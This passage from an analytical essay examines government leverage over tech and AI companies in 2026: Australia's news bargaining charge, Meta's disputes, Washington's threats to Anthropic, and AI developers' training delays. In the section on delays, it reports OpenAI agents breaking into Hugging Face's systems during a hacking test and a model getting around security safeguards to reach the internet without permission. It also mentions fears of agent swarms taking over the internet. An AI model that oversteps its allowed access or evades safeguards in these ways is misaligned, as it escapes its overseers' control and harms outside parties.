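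A platform also pays less if it makes deals. According to The Straits Times' *Australia passes law to levy tech giants*, each dollar spent with a large publisher reduces the charge by $1.50, and each dollar spent with a small one reduces it by $2. No single deal can cover more than a quarter of the charge. A company that owes A$90 million could reduce its charge to zero with A$60 million in deals with large publishers. ChannelNews' *Australia Passes New Law To Make Tech Giants Pay For News* reports that the government estimates the platforms would pay A$200 million to A$250 million a year if they make deals, or A$350 million to A$400 million if they pay the charge.

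The government will pass the proceeds on to news organizations, mostly according to how many editorial staff they employ. Publishers as a group would therefore get more money if every negotiation failed. That gives them a much better fallback than they had under the code, although a large publisher might still prefer a generous deal of its own.

The law may also limit what publishers can get. In November 2026 Google canceled an agreement worth A$3 million a year with an alliance of about two dozen small publishers and blamed the new law, according to HeadTopics' *Neues Mediengesetz*, a German report. The agreement may not have reduced Google's charge under the law. A$3 million for small publishers should take A$6 million off the charge, but the Australian Taxation Office's *News bargaining incentive* describes the offset as non-refundable, so the agreement would save Google nothing if its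 other deals already cover the charge. Google counts agreements with over 90 Australian news companies since 2021.

Meta has turned to Washington for help in both Australia and Canada. In June it argued that the Australian charge would breach the trade agreement with the United States and could provoke an American response (Constantin, 2026, *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax*). Australia passed the charge anyway, at a higher rate than the 2.25 percent in its April draft (IBFD, *Australia passes law to levy tech giants*). Canada may be more vulnerable because it depends far more on trade with the United States, and it dropped its digital services tax in 2025 for the sake of trade talks. Rachel Curran, Meta's policy director in Canada, said the news dispute would "very likely" be settled in such talks. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government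 to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, interprets her statement as a pressure tactic.

### Models that a company can copy, switch off and replace

American AI developers could ask Washington for the same kind of help against a European rule. That help would be less dependable for a company in a dispute with Washington, as Anthropic was for most of 2026. Governments could also copy the Australian charge more easily for some developers than for others. Google could withhold its Gemini models from a country and still owe a charge on its search advertising there. A company that sells only AI models has no other local business to tax, so it could avoid the charge by leaving, though it would lose all its sales there.

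The news disputes also suggest looking at how much an AI company would give up by carrying out an exit threat. Meta gave up a part of its service that earned little and kept its advertising. OpenAI would have had to leave the whole EU market or move its headquarters out of California to carry out its warnings. A developer that withheld only one feature, such as image generation, would be in a position much closer to Meta's.

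Other parts of the comparison fail because a model can be copied. Only one company at a time can pump the oil from a well, but a government could take a copy of a model's weights and leave the developer with its own. The developer would lose less than an oil company does in a takeover, and the government could use the model without running the developer. A government might therefore demand a copy instead of ownership. Studies of the oil industry count takeovers, so they may be a poor guide to how often governments would make this smaller demand.

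An oil company that leaves a country leaves its wells behind, but a developer that serves customers over the internet can cut them off the same day, as Anthropic's June shutdown showed. This reverses Vernon's bargain for a ministry that relies on such a model, because the government's position weakens as it builds more on the model. Canadians could still visit publishers' websites during Meta's news block, whereas people who lose a model have to find a competitor's. A cutoff could therefore hurt them much more or much less than the news block did, depending on how good the next-best model is.

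Timing also matters more in AI. Meta could keep blocking news for three years because news didn't become more valuable to it over that time. A developer that withheld a model for three years would probably lose its customers to something better, so its threat is strongest in the first few months. A seized model also loses value over time. If a model loses half its value every six months, a copy that a government takes today will be worth about 6 percent as much after two years, whereas a well-run oil field might still be producing nearly as much as on the day of the takeover.

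## The pace of AI development before and after government threats

Washington threatened Anthropic twice in 2026, over military use in February and over exports in June. If such threats push companies to build AI faster, some sign of it might be visible by now. A company that sped up in response might buy more computing power than it had planned, start training its next model sooner or bring a release forward. A threat probably made little difference if companies that the government left alone sped up just as much, if spending rose no faster than sales, or if the new schedule followed a strong Chinese release.

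Any effect of a threat on the pace of development could take a long time to appear. Developers order chips far ahead and spend months training and testing a model, so a model released in spring 2026 is weak evidence of how its developer reacted to a threat made that February. A company may also have begun preparing before anyone threatened it.

### Three scores and some release dates

One crude test is to compare how fast the best models improved before and after Hegseth's ultimatum in the Pentagon dispute. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 150 on August 7, 2025, and 155.6 on February 5, 2026, nineteen days before the ultimatum. By September 3, 2026, it was 167.

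| Period | Rise in the best score | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 to February 5, 2026 | 5.6 | 11 |
| February 5 to September 3, 2026 | 11.4 | 20 |
| Whole period | 17 | 16 |

Progress seems to have nearly doubled in speed, but the result depends heavily on the middle score. If that score were two points higher, the two rates would be 15 and 16 points a year. Epoch re-estimates its scores when new benchmark results come in, and although a two-point correction would be large, a smaller one would still narrow the difference. The result also depends on the end date, because the best score jumps when a strong model comes out and then stays flat until the next one. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and a test that stopped a day earlier would give a lower second rate. The US government aimed its threats at Anthropic, whereas OpenAI made the top-scoring models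 on the first and last dates and had signed its own deal with the Pentagon.

At Anthropic's invitation, researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they credited much of the increase to help from AI. That help explains how Anthropic could go faster, but its motive for doing so could have been competition, customers or fear of the government.

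Anthropic's release dates don't suggest that the threats made it hurry. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Anthropic therefore kept its best model from most customers during the ultimatum, the ban and the first court rulings. It did give Mythos to selected organizations in April, which was enough to interest White House officials, so a company can gain leverage from a model without selling it widely.

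Google faced no comparable threat and was at least as quick. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Release counts are a poor measure of speed because a company can call a small improvement a new model, but these counts don't suggest that the threatened company was moving fastest.

### A weaker pledge on the day of the ultimatum

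A new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline. The policy describes the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, whatever other companies did. The new version does not require a pause if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

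Anthropic gave competition as its main reason. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that stopped could no longer do useful safety research. It also pointed out that governments had done little to regulate AI, and that no company could build some of the strongest safeguards alone.

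The ultimatum can't have caused a policy that took effect the same day. The dispute with the Pentagon went back to the previous fall, so it could have influenced the drafting, but the change gave Hegseth nothing he had asked for. He wanted fewer limits on how the military used Claude and had not complained that Anthropic was building too slowly. The government's inaction may have mattered more than its threats, because a law that required every developer to keep the same safeguards would have weakened the argument for dropping the pledge.

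### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's prospectus is useful evidence of its motives because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Mowshowitz concludes from it that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and in its full form a model would build its successor without human involvement. He reads the filing to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop. The company also warns, in a passage quoted by Tech Trenches, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue.

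Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. Mowshowitz still considers this growth of 45 percent over three months disappointing, and attributes the shortfall mainly to a period when Anthropic's models were less useful in practice than OpenAI's. Each percentage point of growth in that quarter was worth about $116 million, more than a year of the Pentagon agreement at its maximum value. If slightly weaker models reduced Anthropic's growth by even a few points, its customers gave it a far stronger reason to build quickly than the loss of that agreement did.

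Spending followed a similar pattern. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, about $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. It spent more than $7.3 billion in the first half of 2026, but its revenue had grown so much that it made an operating profit in the second quarter. A company building at any price to protect itself from the government would probably have spent that profit instead.

Anthropic's IPO prospectus describes government action as a risk to the business. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article that relays Politico, lists investigations, selective enforcement of rules and worse treatment in procurement. Anthropic links these risks to its public positions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes the company's warning that its stance on safety could bring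 "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". A company that believes this has a reason to talk less about safety, but that is not a reason to build faster.

This doesn't rule out that Anthropic was building for leverage, since executives who wanted a stronger model to resist the Pentagon would have good reason not to say so in a document the Pentagon can read. But the filing shows that Anthropic had ample commercial reasons to move quickly, so its speed alone is not evidence of a political motive.

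### The companies slow down

The most visible changes of plan in 2026 were delays. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In August, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run, and Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training and testing. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI says this pause had a "real competitive cost".

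In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for a broader slowdown. One was the attack on Hugging Face, after which he worried that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. The other was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it had become better at helping to build the next generation. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He now believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger.

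Amodei announced a delay of his own on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what people intend. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's statement that no safety incident prompted the decision.

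A six-week delay would use up a large part of a typical lead. Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic led its American rivals by three months, the delay would use up almost half of that lead. It would use up roughly 10 to 25 percent of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese models.

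The delay is only partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to work on safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow. Smaller-scale research has continued, and Amodei expects it to make up for some of the lost time. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

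Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, though safety work can start at once. If a company trained three such models a year, this wait would cover about 12 percent of the year, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would cover about half to three-quarters. During each wait, the company's researchers would have to rely on an older model.

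OpenAI announced no new delay that day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman ask for shared standards and complain that the company makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals do the same. They propose thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI will publish its own perplexity scores over time, although they are commercially sensitive. Publishing the scores gives rivals some of the information they would need to slow down together.

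The June export order may be part of the reason Anthropic is holding back releases. A second recall would hurt the company more now that it has public shareholders, so it has good reason to fix its misuse detection before releasing anything, even if nobody repeats the threat. The order seems less likely to explain the training delay, because an untrained model can't fail a safety test.

### Doubts about the delay

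Outsiders can't easily check whether the delay happened. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. The prospectus had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in October. The post accepts that Anthropic delayed something, since lying in a prospectus carries legal risk, but objects that the company presented the same fact to investors as a risk and to everyone else as leadership. The products that bring in money this year came out on schedule, including two new models ten days before the stock market debut.

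Independent evaluators inside the company could answer part of this objection. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI followed. But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has fully kept the promise, partly because both want to protect trade secrets.

Investors don't seem to have minded the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. But the rise doesn't show that they liked the news, because a large index provider was adding the stock to its indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy. Anthropic is also unusually free to ignore investors. Its founders control most of the votes, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, it must weigh the responsible development of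 AI against its stockholders' financial interests. A developer without this structure might find a similar delay harder to defend to its shareholders.

A more serious criticism is that the large companies want rules that suit them. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is one version of this. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that if rules apply only to laboratories with many lawyers, those laboratories will write them and shut everyone else out. He also complains that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would control AI.

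Fixed costs favor large companies. Suppose the audits, tests and evaluators cost a developer $200 million a year. That is 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 40 percent of revenue for a challenger with $500 million in sales. Small start-ups that never train a frontier model would pay nothing, so the burden would fall on the few companies trying to catch up with the leaders.

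Other parts of Amodei's proposal don't fit the charge as well. A company looking for protection would normally want one federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields companies that obey it from lawsuits. Amodei instead wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and he thinks companies should remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. The waiting period would also slow recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's business plan depends on, by Mowshowitz's reading.

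Some critics suspect Anthropic wants a speed limit because Google is about to overtake it. A company that expects to fall behind does gain from a rule that keeps competitors in their current order. But Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, before Google's run of releases, and in October Mowshowitz thought Anthropic clearly had the best model available.

Mowshowitz's criticism bears more directly on speed. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices attract recruits and customers and other companies copy them. He admits that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and drawing its rivals into the same race. That race could keep development fast even if no government had made threats.

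### Offering to slow down

President Trump opposes slowing AI development and said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The usual argument against a slowdown is that it would let China catch up.

A concession is worth something in a negotiation only if the other side wants it. If Anthropic offered this administration slower development in return for, say, an end to its exclusion from military contracts, the president would regard the slowdown as a loss. Anthropic could instead threaten to slow down, but one company doing so alone would not worry the government. Suppose a slowdown cost Anthropic $1 billion a year, while the government, which can buy from OpenAI and Google instead, lost $200 million. Under the formula for threats, the bargain would shift by $400 million a year against Anthropic.

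The threat of a slowdown would be stronger if every leading American developer took part, because the government would then have no domestic substitute. But an agreement to slow down together, like a joint exit, might break competition law. Amodei writes in his September essay that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The government can therefore block the only kind of slowdown that would put much pressure on it.

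The government values restraint in releasing models, since in June it cut off Fable but issued no order against OpenAI, which had agreed to limit GPT-5.6. Companies can therefore gain something in Washington by delaying a release, but so far not by slowing down training. This rewards companies that build quickly and keep the results to themselves, which makes it harder for rivals and regulators to tell how far ahead anyone is.

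Amodei tries to make slowing down more attractive to the government by combining it with tighter limits on China. If Chinese developers had less computing power, American companies could take longer without losing their lead. He supports three bills on chips and chip-making equipment, according to Mowshowitz. This puts him at odds with an administration that has allowed Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China.

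Going slowly could also weaken Anthropic's position as a supplier. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-June, less than four months after the break, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on a single provider. If a company delays training its next model, such a customer has more time to finish replacing the company, and competitors have more time to win the contracts.

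Other parts of government may value the offer more. Lotz writes that pressure for new restrictions is growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift, although Trump can still veto what a Democratic Congress passes. California, which already has both companies' proposals, can act without him. Congress could still block a state law by barring states from regulating AI, as the White House has urged.
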